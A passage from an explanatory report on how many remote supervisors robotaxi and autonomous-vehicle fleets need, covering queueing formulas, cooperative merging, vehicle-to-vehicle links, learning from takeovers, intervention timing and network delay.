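The loss formula holds for any distribution of handling times with the same mean, so another of Hickert and colleagues' concerns doesn't affect coverage. Their proof assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common. They point out that this is unrealistic, because supervising a merge rarely takes close to zero seconds, and suggest a modified distribution or a simulation instead. But if 95 percent of calls took 15 seconds and the rest took 5 minutes and 15 seconds, the mean would still be 30 seconds and the region would still need 11 supervisors.

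Virtamo proves this for a single server by following the cycle between busy and idle periods. On average, a busy period lasts one handling time, $h$, and the wait for the next call lasts $1/\lambda$. The server is therefore busy for a share $h/(h + 1/\lambda) = a/(1+a)$ of the time, as the formula gives for $k = 1$. The calculation uses only the mean handling time. The proof for larger teams is harder.

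The formula depends on calls arriving at random and independently, which is a reasonable approximation for a large fleet in ordinary conditions. Fodor notes in *EP2200 Queueing theory and teletraffic systems* that when many customers each make occasional requests, the combined requests come close to this pattern. The approximation fails when a common cause, such as a network outage, makes many vehicles call together. The highest coverage figures depend most on the assumption of random, independent calls because they describe very rare coincidences.

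The average rate also changes during the day, so a fleet needs a separate calculation for each hour. In 2024, Hickert and colleagues estimated the number and length of calls for each hour of a simulated day. They also counted the most supervisors needed at any one second. A team of that size would have covered every call that day, but another day could have a higher peak, so they used the loss formula for long-term staffing.

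### When calls can wait

A robotaxi that has stopped safely and requests advice can wait for a supervisor. Its passengers lose time and it may block traffic, but the call remains useful. For such calls, the important figures are how many have to wait and for how long. Erlang's waiting formula gives the chance that a call has to wait, which Fodor calculates from the loss formula's $P_k$:

$$D_k = \frac{k\,P_k}{k - a(1 - P_k)}$$

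The average wait, counting calls that get an immediate answer as zero, is

$$\text{mean wait} = \frac{D_k\,h}{k - a}$$

where $h$ is the mean handling time. The denominator is the team's spare capacity, so waits grow without limit as the load approaches the number of supervisors. For the same 400 calls of 30 seconds, the results are:

| Supervisors | Share of time busy | Calls that wait | Mean wait | Calls that wait over 30 seconds |
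| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 83% | 66% | 30 seconds | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 6 seconds | 6% |
| 6 | 56% | 15% | 1.7 seconds | 1% |

Three supervisors can handle only 360 calls an hour, so the queue would grow by 40 calls an hour. Six can answer 99 percent of calls within 30 seconds, compared with the 11 needed to answer 99.9 percent of merging AVs immediately.

When a team is busy nearly all the time, a modest increase in calls can make waits much longer. With four supervisors, an increase from 400 to 456 calls an hour raises the mean wait from 30 seconds to over 2 minutes. The same is true of one person working alone. For a single server, lecture notes from the Technion give an average wait of one handling time when the server is busy 50 percent of the time, nine handling times at 90 percent, and 19 at 95 percent.

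Large teams can work closer to capacity than small ones without long waits. Four supervisors with 400 calls an hour and forty with 4,000 are both busy 83 percent of the time, but the mean wait is 30 seconds for the team of four and under one second for the team of forty.

Call length matters more when vehicles queue. A team of three can serve 200 calls of 30 seconds with a mean wait of 6.7 seconds, or 400 calls of 15 seconds with a mean wait of 3.4 seconds. The load is the same, but a supervisor becomes free sooner when calls are short. The spread of handling times matters too, because the waiting formula, unlike the loss formula, is exact only for exponentially distributed times. A few very long calls could make waits much longer than the formula predicts.

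The loss formula underestimates how often all supervisors are busy when vehicles wait for help, because the waiting vehicles add to the work later. With six supervisors in the example, the formula gives a 7 percent chance that everyone is busy, but the true figure is 15 percent. TU Berlin warns students against applying the formula to a call centre where customers wait on hold.

Eleven supervisors on standby for merges are idle 70 percent of the time. In a fleet that also gets calls from stopped vehicles, they could answer those calls while idle, if they could drop them the moment a merging AV needed help.

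*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes a nationwide US estimate based on the waiting formula. If software did all the driving and each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. Under these assumptions, only about 2,400 would be busy at once on average. The rest presumably cover other shifts and busier hours. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California. If each vehicle needed help every four hours, the load would be about 100 times as large.

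### When one problem needs many people

Some proposals require more than one person per call. Hampshire and colleagues, who proposed having several people respond in advance to simulated futures, analyse that idea in a second paper, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, written with Andrew Daw and Jamol Pender. Each time a vehicle needs help, the system creates a batch of perhaps 100 or 500 short tasks at once. If the same work arrived as independent calls, it would flow more smoothly and require fewer spare people.

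"Scalable human supervision of autonomous vehicles: fewer and shorter human interventions" calculates staffing for driverless taxis that each cover 70,000 miles a year. Each taxi needs help once every 5,205 miles, the rate Cruise reported in San Francisco for 2018, and each task takes one minute on average. With batches of 500, a small fleet would need more operators than vehicles, because even one request would occupy hundreds of people. At about 1,000 taxis, the system needs at most one operator per vehicle, and larger fleets need fewer operators per vehicle.

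For all peak-hour traffic in the New York area, the estimate is about 27 to 28 operators for each task in a batch, so batches of 100 would require roughly 2,700 to 2,850 people. The lower figure is enough if the team only has to avoid being overloaded already when a batch arrives, while the higher one is needed to start the whole batch at once. Because of the pooling effect, operators would be busy 83 to 87 percent of the time in New York but only 65 to 73 percent in the smaller Phoenix area.

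Hickert and colleagues treat their coverage measure as parallel to the one in this model. The main difference is that each of their supervisors controls one vehicle for a whole merge, while the operators in the batch model only advise on what a vehicle might do.

### When remote drivers drive every trip

Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, study a ride-hailing service in which a remote driver controls the car from when it sets off to collect a passenger until the trip ends. The service still saves labour, because a driver who finishes a trip can immediately start another in a car across town. The number of drivers it can do without depends on the size of its fleet.

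Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, gives a fuller account of the same model. When cars are plentiful, a very large system can, in the limit, do without at least half of the drivers with little loss of service. When cars are scarce, having fewer drivers than cars can even increase the number of passengers served. If every car has a driver, the service keeps accepting passengers until hardly any cars are free. The nearest free car may then be far away, so drivers spend more time on long pick-ups. With fewer drivers, some cars always remain free, so pick-ups are shorter and each driver completes more trips.

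These results apply to customers who leave if no driver is free. If customers wait instead, having fewer drivers can sometimes stop the queue from growing indefinitely. Erlang's formulas cannot produce either effect because they treat the mean handling time as fixed, whereas here it depends on how many cars are in use.

Freight trucks offer less flexibility. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks under 360 combinations of settings. In an extreme case with three remote drivers for every ten trucks and a single nine-hour shift, the trucks took longer to complete their tours than in the baseline because they had to wait for a driver and then for the driver to take over.

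### When supervisors have other work

Remote staff may also have duties besides helping machines. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that share human support with a hospital's existing transport staff. Without robots, the staff were busy 47 percent of the time and completed all their deliveries, although 6.6 percent were late. Adding two robots raised the share of late deliveries by 0.37 percentage points overall and by 0.82 points for urgent deliveries. Every robot fleet tested increased lateness once the simulation included the time people spent supporting the robots. That time more than tripled when the fleet grew from one robot to four. Staff who appear to have spare time can therefore still be unavailable when a machine needs help.

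When several vehicles are waiting, a company must also decide which one to help first. The *FleetAgent* system (2026) identifies the vehicles most likely to need an operator and summarizes their situations from short data messages. Better ordering reduces the harm from waiting, and a quick summary could shorten handling time.

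## How can vehicles need help less often?

The staffing formulas assume a fixed number of calls, but a fleet can reduce it. Calls at a merge depend partly on the other traffic, because the trigger must allow for every highway vehicle accelerating as hard as it can. An AV could merge alone more often if some of those vehicles announced their plans, and more often still if they made room for it. Better driving software could also prevent calls, at merges and elsewhere.

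Hickert and colleagues compare three types of AV. All three accept remote control and call a supervisor for risky merges. They differ in how they behave on the highway when another AV is about to merge.

| Type of AV | Shares its planned path | Makes room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconnected | No | No |
| Connected but not cooperative | Yes | No |
| Cooperative | Yes | Yes |

For the merging AV, an unconnected AV on the highway is no different from a human-driven car.

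### Sharing a planned path

A car travelling at 30 m/s could be anywhere in the next 169 metres within 5 seconds, so the trigger treats that whole stretch as dangerous. If the car is a connected AV, it sends its planned path to the merging AV, which only has to check whether both will be at the merge point at the same time. In the ring road formula, a connected AV's reachable distance shrinks to its length plus any safety margin.

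In the earlier example of 20 vehicles on a 10-kilometre ring, the chance that at least one could reach the merge point within 5 seconds was at most 34 percent. If six of the 20 are connected AVs, each 5 metres long, the limit falls to 24 percent. That figure allows no margin around the connected AVs, and few people would want to merge that close to another car. Keeping 30 metres (one second of driving) clear both ahead of and behind each connected AV raises the limit to about 28 percent.

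A planned path is useful only if the AV can keep to it, and a human driver ahead might brake without warning. Hickert and colleagues argue that such braking would not endanger the merge. If the human brakes far from the merge point, the connected AV behind is far from it too. If the human brakes just before the merge point, the human's car is close enough to reach it and has already triggered a call. The hardest case is when the human brakes just after passing the merge point. The human's car can have passed without triggering a call only if the merging AV was too far away to reach the merge point within the horizon, so there is at least that long to react.

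### Making room

A cooperative AV also speeds up or slows down to leave a gap. When it slows, it holds back the human drivers behind it, so they cannot reach the merge point either. Only the human-driven cars ahead of it can still trigger a call. In the worst case, they are all ahead of it, and the cooperative AV can only keep itself out of the way.

Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper calculates the benefit when all vehicles are at random, independent positions on the ring. Let $d$ be a human-driven car's reachable distance as a share of the ring, and $S$ the number of cooperative AVs. Hickert and colleagues derive the result from the position of the cooperative AV nearest to the merge point, but it is simpler to start from the human-driven car:

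1. Suppose the car is a distance $h$ from the merge point, again as a share of the ring. It can trigger a call only if $h$ is no greater than $d$.
2. It also needs a clear road. Each cooperative AV is farther from the merge point than the car with probability $1-h$, so all $S$ of them are farther away with probability $(1-h)^S$.
3. Adding this up over all positions within reach gives the chance that the car triggers a call:

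$$\int_0^d (1-h)^S\,dh = \frac{1-(1-d)^{S+1}}{S+1}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and no cooperative AVs, the chance is 0.100. Five cooperative AVs reduce it by 21.9 percent, to $(1-0.9^6)/6 \approx 0.078$, and fifteen would reduce it by 49 percent. A $d$ of 0.1 is realistic, since Hickert and colleagues estimate 0.08 to 0.11 for interstates in Washington and California.

The theorem is worded as a limit on the chance that any vehicle triggers a call, but its proof covers just one human-driven car. The chance for the whole ring follows from the same assumptions. A call happens only if the vehicle nearest to the merge point is human-driven and within reach. With $H$ human-driven cars, the chance is

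$$\frac{H}{H+S}\left(1-(1-d)^{H+S}\right)$$

For 11 human-driven cars and five cooperative AVs, this is 56 percent. It would be about 69 percent if the AVs shared their paths but didn't make room, and 81 percent if they were unconnected. In this example, sharing paths and making room contribute about equally.

Assuming random positions probably understates the benefit, because drivers will bunch up behind a slowing AV. Hickert and colleagues therefore also model a platoon, in which human-driven cars are most likely to be just behind a cooperative AV. With 16 vehicles on the ring and $d = 0.1$, each human-driven car's chance of triggering a call falls by about 44 percent with five cooperative AVs and by 68 percent with 15.

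### Why mixed traffic is hardest

As AVs replace human-driven cars, more of the merging vehicles are AVs that may need a supervisor. More of the highway vehicles also share their paths, if they are connected, and make room, if they are cooperative. The table applies the formula above to 16 vehicles on the ring and shows the number of calls per 100 merging vehicles, including human-driven ones. It ignores the small space that connected AVs take up.

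| AV share of traffic | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 50% | 41 | 28 | 20 |
| 75% | 61 | 26 | 15 |
| 100% | 81 | 0 | 0 |

Calls from unconnected AVs rise in proportion to their numbers. Calls from the other two types rise and then fall as AVs become more common. When AVs make up 50 percent of traffic, half of the merging vehicles might need help, and half of the highway vehicles have human drivers who might get in the way. Hickert and colleagues find the same pattern, with the lowest coverage when AVs and human-driven cars are about equally common.

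They also find that this low point comes at a smaller AV share when the AVs cooperate, but leave the reason open. The simple formula shows the same shift, with calls peaking when AVs make up about 60 percent of traffic if they are only connected and about 50 percent if they cooperate. A likely reason is that each cooperative AV offsets the effect of some human drivers as well as its own, so the benefit outweighs the growing number of merges at a smaller AV share.

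The number of calls per AV keeps falling as AVs make up more of the traffic. With cooperation, 100 merging AVs produce 61 calls when AVs are a quarter of the traffic, but only 20 when they are three quarters. A supervisor can therefore supervise more AVs as they become more common.

### From fewer calls to higher coverage

Hickert and colleagues put such probabilities into the loss formula to estimate coverage for a network of highways. They used a version of the platoon case in which human-driven cars ahead of the first cooperative AV are evenly spread. In that version, five cooperative AVs cut each car's chance of triggering a call by 48 percent. When cooperative AVs make up 30 percent of traffic, the team of supervisors covers 99.9999 percent of the merges that need a supervisor. Without cooperation, the same team covers just over 90 percent. MIT News reports that the team has one supervisor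 for every 47 AVs.

Cooperation lowers the share of unanswered calls by a factor of about 100,000, but it only has to cut the load by slightly more than half to do so, because the loss formula is very sensitive to load for large teams. A team of 45 covers 90 percent of calls at a load of 44 and 99.9999 percent at a load of 20.

The labour saving is smaller. Reducing the load from 44 to 20 would cut the number of supervisors a company needs to cover 99.9999 percent of calls from 79 to 45, a saving of 43 percent. In the 2024 simulation of Californian traffic, where cooperative AVs changed lanes to make room, Hickert and colleagues also found a saving of up to 43 percent compared with unconnected AVs.

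Wu, the senior researcher, told MIT News that preventing the need for supervision is the best way to improve reliability. That is true of coverage, and it also removes the risk of a supervisor's mistake. But the safety of the merge then depends entirely on the software in both vehicles.

### What cooperation takes for granted

The size of the benefit depends on where the model places the human-driven cars. If $d$ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a cooperative AV is rarely between the merge point and a car within reach of it. Five cooperative AVs then reduce the chance of a call by only 2.5 percent if positions are random. The platoon model still gives a 30 percent reduction, but most of that comes from the assumed bunching, which puts fewer human-driven cars near the merge point. Hickert and colleagues chose some of these distributions to make the calculation tractable, and they suggest using traffic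 simulations to find out how vehicles would really be spread.

The model also has only one lane. On an ordinary highway, a driver stuck behind a slowing cooperative AV can overtake it and return to the right-hand lane near the merge point. This would undo much of the benefit, unless several cooperative AVs slowed side by side.

A cooperative AV also needs time to slow down. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s and would reach the merge point in 5.5 seconds, at the same moment as the merging AV. To arrive 2 seconds later, it would have to brake at about 2.1 m/s² all the way and would reach the merge point at 14 m/s (31 mph). With 15 seconds' notice, it could brake at 0.4 m/s² and arrive at 23 m/s. Hickert and colleagues assume that cooperative AVs start slowing early enough for the drivers behind to respond safely. They leave the effect on traffic flow to later work.

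They also exclude places where congestion regularly forms around the merge point, because they study high-speed merging. But that kind of congestion might form if many AVs slowed down near busy ramps to let others in.

### Can cars talk to each other yet?

Both connected and cooperative AVs need a radio link that cars from different makers can use. Progress has been slow because the first car with a link gains nothing from it. The US tested vehicle-to-vehicle links and planned to require them, then dropped the plan, according to Forbes India's *V2V Communication May Become Mandatory in India to Boost Road Safety*. Toyota paused its US rollout in 2019, partly because other carmakers were doing so little, ITS International reported.

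US carmakers now have settled rules for direct radio links but no obligation to use the links. In November 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted final rules that let carmakers and road agencies deploy direct links based on cellular technology without temporary waivers, according to ITS America's *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024). The rules for the older short-range radio system lapse on 14 December 2026, as PolicyRisk's *FCC Corrects Rules for How Robot Cars Will Chat* notes. The FCC did not prescribe a communication standard, so carmakers rely on standards from the engineering body SAE, according to the industry group 5GAA (2025).

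India plans to go further, with draft rules published in 2026 that would require vehicle-to-vehicle links in all new cars, trucks, buses and two- and three-wheelers made from October 2028. Each vehicle would broadcast its speed, position, direction and acceleration to others within about 300 metres, according to The Indian Express' *Cars in India will soon ‘talk’ to each other* (2026). Industry figures quoted in Patel's *Auto firms comfortable with V2V rollout after longer implementation window* (2026) say success will depend on links working between different makes.

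Even if every car had a link of this kind, human-driven cars would not be "connected" in Hickert and colleagues' sense, because they have no planned path to send. The trigger already uses each vehicle's current position and speed to calculate its reachable distance. Better data would help when the AV's sensors miss a car, but the dangerous stretch of road shrinks only when the trigger has information about what the vehicle will do next.

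A robotaxi company could share planned paths within its own fleet without waiting for other carmakers. The benefit would be small while the fleet made up only a small part of the traffic. If positions are random, one cooperative AV among 16 vehicles lowers each human-driven car's chance of triggering a call by only 5 percent.

### Learning from interventions

Better driving software prevents calls for human help without relying on other vehicles, and past interventions are useful for training it. Software trained only on good human driving has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because good drivers rarely get into those situations. DAgger addresses this by letting the software drive and asking an expert what to do in the situations it gets into. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several successors. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger requests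 help in unfamiliar or risky situations. Sirius, a method for robots at work, also treats a takeover as evidence of how much the human trusted the robot.

However, software can learn the wrong behavior from takeovers. Drivers often step in late, so software that copies them learns to react late. They also step in when nothing is wrong, which teaches the software to abandon a good plan. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues tried to correct for both problems using 11,162 takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai.

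The researchers first shifted each human correction earlier in half-second steps, which produced several versions of what the driver might have done with more foresight. When a car had failed to move to the right before a turn, for instance, the shifted versions changed lanes sooner. Some shifted paths ran off the road, so the researchers added variations of the software's own plans as alternatives. They then trained a neural network to score all of these paths, and counted the paths recorded just before a takeover as undesirable. Finally, they retrained the planning part of the driving software. For the last 6 seconds before each takeover, it learned from the best-scoring path if that path scored clearly higher than the recorded one.

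The team tested the resulting software in computer reconstructions of real scenes that responded to its driving. The original software succeeded in 70.87 percent of cases. Copying the human corrections directly raised this to 75.30 percent, and the new method raised it to 81.60 percent. The new method therefore produced 37 percent fewer failures than the original software. If calls fell by the same share in the region with 400 calls an hour, the region would need nine supervisors instead of 11 for 99.9 percent coverage.

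That reading is optimistic, because a success rate in reconstructed scenes doesn't measure how often vehicles call for help on the road. Also, people sitting in the car made the takeovers, and 35.8 percent of the takeovers concerned navigation. A robotaxi that misses a turn can often take another route without human help.

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) had 43 people drive a curvy rural road in a simulator with a Porsche assistance system that controls speed. One version of the system always behaved the same way, while the other learned from each driver's use of the pedals and speed setting. Because people tend to react late and too strongly, the learning version applied the driver's pedal corrections slightly earlier and averaged them with its original speed. Drivers intervened during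 54.68 percent of driving time with the fixed version and 22.97 percent with the learning version.

This is a large drop, but these drivers were adjusting the speed to their taste, which a remote supervisor would not do. Everyone drove the fixed version first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The learning version also stored earlier speed settings, and the researchers counted only new changes. Drivers did avoid repeating their adjustments, though some found it difficult to undo a change the system had learned from an accidental input.

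Learning from interventions may get harder as they become rarer. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), driving got worse when the researchers limited human intervention to 1,500 video frames. They suspect the software had too few examples to predict correctly when a human should take over. A growing fleet might make up for this, since more vehicles can produce more interventions even if each needs less help.

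### Getting an answer without a person

A vehicle in difficulty could also consult another program before it calls a human. *UniIntervene++* uses a software agent, instead of a human, to decide when to step in while a robot learns, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A human remains as a backup. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to driving. When the predicted danger is too high, an expert driving program temporarily takes control, and the main software learns from the expert program's actions.

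A second program can save human time only if it succeeds where the first one fails. If both have learned from the same kind of data, they may well fail in the same unusual situations, and the second program's confidence could then keep the vehicle from calling a human when it should.

Some problems also go away by themselves. A delivery van blocking a robotaxi may drive off, or a highway car that threatened a merge may change lanes. If the vehicle keeps checking while its request is in the queue, it can withdraw the request before anyone starts on it. In their 2024 simulation, Hickert and colleagues instead kept a supervisor with the AV from the first moment of possible conflict to the last, even if the danger disappeared in between, because another car might arrive.

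### When fewer calls are not an improvement

A fleet can reduce its calls for help by making the trigger less cautious. For example, shortening the horizon from 8 to 5 seconds reduces calls, but the AV drives no better and the supervisor has less time to take over. Outsiders may find such a change hard to notice, particularly if the software adjusts its own threshold, as in *Self-Aware Active Learning*.

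Takeovers can also become less frequent because each one lasts longer. In a test of urban navigation software, *AURA* (2026) varied how long a human kept control after taking over. With longer takeovers, the human was already in control when the next problem came up, so the number of takeovers fell but total human time rose.

Slow answers have a similar effect. A team with too few supervisors would record fewer interventions because more problems disappeared before anyone answered. Other vehicles may interrupt their trips while the problem remains. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A count of completed interventions would miss that interruption.

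It is also unclear what should count as an intervention. A February 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened around 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles. The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may cover different events. May Mobility, another robotaxi company, cited the lack of a standard measure as one reason it did not disclose its rate. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fall comes from better driving without knowing the rate and what triggers a request.

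*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions need not mean progress if failures increase. For cars, changes in interventions and failures are hard to compare over a short period. If a fleet makes thousands of calls for help a day, a drop in calls can show up within days, but serious crashes are so rare that an increase might take months or years to detect.

A company can test its own trigger much sooner by running the old version silently alongside the new one on the same trips. If both call for help less often than before, the driving or the traffic has become easier. If the old trigger would still have called as often as before, the new trigger caused the drop, and the company can examine each skipped call to see whether a human was needed.

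## How can each intervention be made shorter?

Hickert and colleagues' second goal is to shorten the interventions a fleet cannot avoid. Each intervention has several parts, and a method that shortens one part may leave the rest unchanged. For example, a faster network hardly helps a person who needs half a minute to work out why the vehicle has stopped.

### The parts of an intervention

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) divides an intervention into twelve steps, based on answers from nine people with experience of remote operation. The vehicle recognises a problem, notifies an operator and brings itself to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the scene and chooses a way to help, which the vehicle must approve. Once past the problem, the vehicle checks that it can drive itself again. The operator hands back control, watches briefly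 and disconnects.

The time a vehicle takes to notice a problem and stop delays its passengers but does not count as handling time.

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) timed the later parts of an intervention. From a desk with seven screens, 34 people with engineering degrees helped simulated shuttle buses. Each request came with a description of the problem and a suggested action. On average, participants accepted a request within 6 to 7.5 seconds. They then took 33 seconds to clear a bus to drive through a puddle its software couldn't handle, 46 seconds to choose a new route around a closed road, and 51 seconds to set waypoints around a vehicle blocking the lane.

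| Part | Ways to shorten it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Earlier detection by the vehicle | Not part of handling time |
| Assignment | Automatic matching with a free, qualified person | 6 to 7.5 seconds |
| Transmission | Faster connections | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each way |
| Understanding | Marking the obstacle, showing the vehicle's plan | 33 to 51 seconds, including deciding and acting |
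| Deciding | Suggesting suitable actions | Included above |
| Acting | Approving a path instead of steering or drawing one | Included above |
| Release | Automatic return to self-driving | No separate figure |

Giving clearance takes very little input, so operators presumably spent most of those 33 seconds looking at the scene and finding their way around the screens. Setting waypoints took 17 seconds longer, though the simulated scenes also differed in length. If every vehicle needed help twice an hour, one person could serve at most about 54 vehicles needing clearance, or about 35 needing waypoints.

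Real operators might be faster because they use the equipment every day, or slower because they don't know in advance which three problems to expect. The figures also can't be compared with takeover times for drivers inside a car, because the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) counts those only up to the driver's first conscious input.

Schrank and colleagues also tested how a second task affects the speed of helping a bus. While helping the buses, participants listened to a series of digits and reported whether each one matched an earlier digit. When they had to compare each digit with the one two back instead of the one just before it, they took 6.8 seconds (17 percent) longer to help a bus. They were not significantly slower with this harder version than with no second task, but the trials without one came first, so practice may have hidden some of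 the slowdown. The researchers suggest having someone else do work such as talking to passengers.

### Steering past an obstacle or approving a path

In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024), eight experts compared six ways of helping a stopped vehicle. In one scenario, a double-parked car blocks the lane and the AV cannot find a way past without crossing a solid centre line. A remote driver would steer the AV around the car. A remote assistant could instead choose from paths the software suggests, or correct the software's picture of its surroundings so that it finds a path itself.

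For the blocked lane, the experts ranked these two kinds of assistance joint first and direct steering fifth. Across all five scenarios, they also judged the same two the quickest and direct steering the slowest. These rankings are opinions based only on videos and descriptions.

Assistance can be quicker because the operator may be free as soon as they send their input. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the blocked lane, then 3 seconds to approve a suggested path or 20 seconds to draw one. The car then needs another 30 seconds to wait for a gap and drive past.

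| What the operator does | Operator's time | Vehicle's delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steers the car past | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Approves a path and leaves | 23 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Draws a path and leaves | 40 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Approves a path and watches | 53 seconds | 53 seconds |

Approving a path takes less than half as much of the operator's time as steering, although the passengers wait slightly longer. This saving disappears if the operator has to watch the car until it is past the obstacle. The experts assumed that the operator could disconnect at once, but Brecht and colleagues list this as an open question. Shi and colleagues argue that the assistant must keep watching after overruling the software about an obstacle. If so, correcting the software's picture of its surroundings would lose much of its advantage.

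Specifying a path can be slower than driving. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), seven experts finished significantly faster with a steering wheel than when they set the path and speed separately, whether with a mouse and keyboard or on a touchscreen, but they liked the steering wheel least. Much of the benefit of assistance may therefore depend on the software proposing a good path that the operator only has to approve.

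Steering also works better when the situation keeps changing. Brecht and colleagues' experts preferred it for a left turn across busy traffic, where a gap may close before the vehicle can use it. Half of them thought that correcting the software's perception could not solve this problem, since the software might perceive everything correctly and still drive too cautiously to make the turn. Brecht and colleagues recommend that fleets offer both assistance and a form of remote driving in which the vehicle can override dangerous inputs.

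### Commands and displays

An operator can also press a button for a standard manoeuvre. In *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts about why vehicles need help. The experts most often mentioned obstacles, followed by problems with road infrastructure, such as roadworks and broken traffic lights. The researchers then drew up 38 possible commands, including passing an obstacle on the left, ignoring a sign and following another vehicle. They argued that these commands would be quicker than steering but did not time them.

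Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, built a touchscreen prototype of the idea. It marks the obstacle on the video and displays the local traffic signs, because an operator joins without having seen the road before. It also puts relevant commands first, which should make deciding quicker. Twelve experienced operators of remote ground vehicles and two developers of such systems used it to deal with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

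All but one participant considered commands a realistic way to guide an AV. Participants explained their thinking aloud as they worked, so the sessions were a poor test of speed, but they did point out ways commands could waste time. Some weren't sure how far the car would go when told to progress slowly. Four were reluctant to use the suggested U-turn at the busy junction because it would not get the car into the traffic it needed to join.

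One participant estimated that commands would work in 7 out of 10 cases and that the rest would need manual driving. With the times from the blocked-lane example, 70 percent of calls would take 23 seconds and 30 percent would take 50 seconds, an average of 31 seconds. That is 38 percent less than if operators steered every time, but the calls that still needed steering would take up nearly half of all operator time.

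Removing information from the screen might also shorten interventions. Wolf and Diermeyer had 36 people guide a car along about 50 metres of road by clicking on photographs. They took an average of 76.7 seconds with a full display and 64.8 seconds with one that showed less while the car drove itself. But everyone used the full display first, on the same stretch of road, so practice could explain the whole improvement. A third of them noticed no difference between the displays. Misclicks rose from 10 to 14, which the researchers attributed to curiosity about what the prototype would do.

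### How companies organise the work

Some companies already have the vehicle propose a solution. May Mobility told Markey that its staff can only suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's proposals, and that the vehicle checks their suggestions before acting. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the vehicle usually stops, describes the situation and sends a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a congested pick-up area.

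Waymo matches each request with an available agent who has the right certification. The agent returns to a common pool after responding. Advice reaches the vehicle in "a matter of seconds" on average, including network delay and the agent's review. This is much faster than the 33 to 51 seconds in Schrank and colleagues' simulation, but Waymo's mix of requests is different and includes simple checks, such as whether a vehicle is empty or clean, as well as paths around obstacles.

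The average may also leave out some of the agents' work. Waymo told Markey that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. If an agent has already started to study the scene, they have spent time on the request without sending any advice. A collision can occupy staff for far longer than an ordinary request, because a special US team deals with the police, the passenger and the tow truck.

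Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live, and all of them recertify every six months. Specialisation probably makes them faster, since they need less time to understand a kind of problem they see repeatedly. But it also divides the pool of supervisors. In the earlier example of 400 merges an hour, the region would need 16 supervisors instead of 11 if half of the calls needed one certificate, half needed another and nobody held both. Certifying people for several types of request avoids most of this increase.

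The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. The experts in Brecht and colleagues' study thought remote assistance worked best for problems that are static and easy to see. If such problems make up a shrinking share of requests, the average intervention could become longer even as the interface improves.

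Tesla has its staff try quick methods first, such as changing a waypoint or nudging the vehicle a short distance. They may drive it directly only after everything else has failed. This keeps most interventions simple, but difficult cases take longer because staff have to try the other options first. Even a longer intervention can be much quicker than sending someone to move the car.

### Network delay

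Network delay is the time a picture or command takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Senator Edward J. Markey's office collected the following one-way delays in 2026. Waymo's figures are medians.

| Company and location | Typical one-way delay |
| --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds |
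| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back |

The worst-case delays were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

The delay affects every steering movement a remote driver makes. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the driver sees where the car was a quarter of a second ago, and each correction arrives another quarter of a second later. At 20 m/s (45 mph), the car travels 10 metres in that half second, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo says it does not use remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to delay.

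Advice needs far fewer exchanges. A half-second round trip adds only 1.5 percent to a 33-second task, and moving the work from Waymo's foreign centres to its US ones would save 0.2 seconds per exchange. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit on delay for assistance, and asked whether delay contributed to the school bus error described earlier. Advice is more likely to be outdated because of the time the operator spends thinking. A child can step into the road while an operator studies the scene for 20 seconds, so the vehicle has to check the advice against what its sensors detect just before it moves.

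Waymo's US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, because delay depends more on the route through the network than on distance. But Markey's office points out that the delay is two thirds longer for the company's foreign staff than for its US staff.

### When to hand control back

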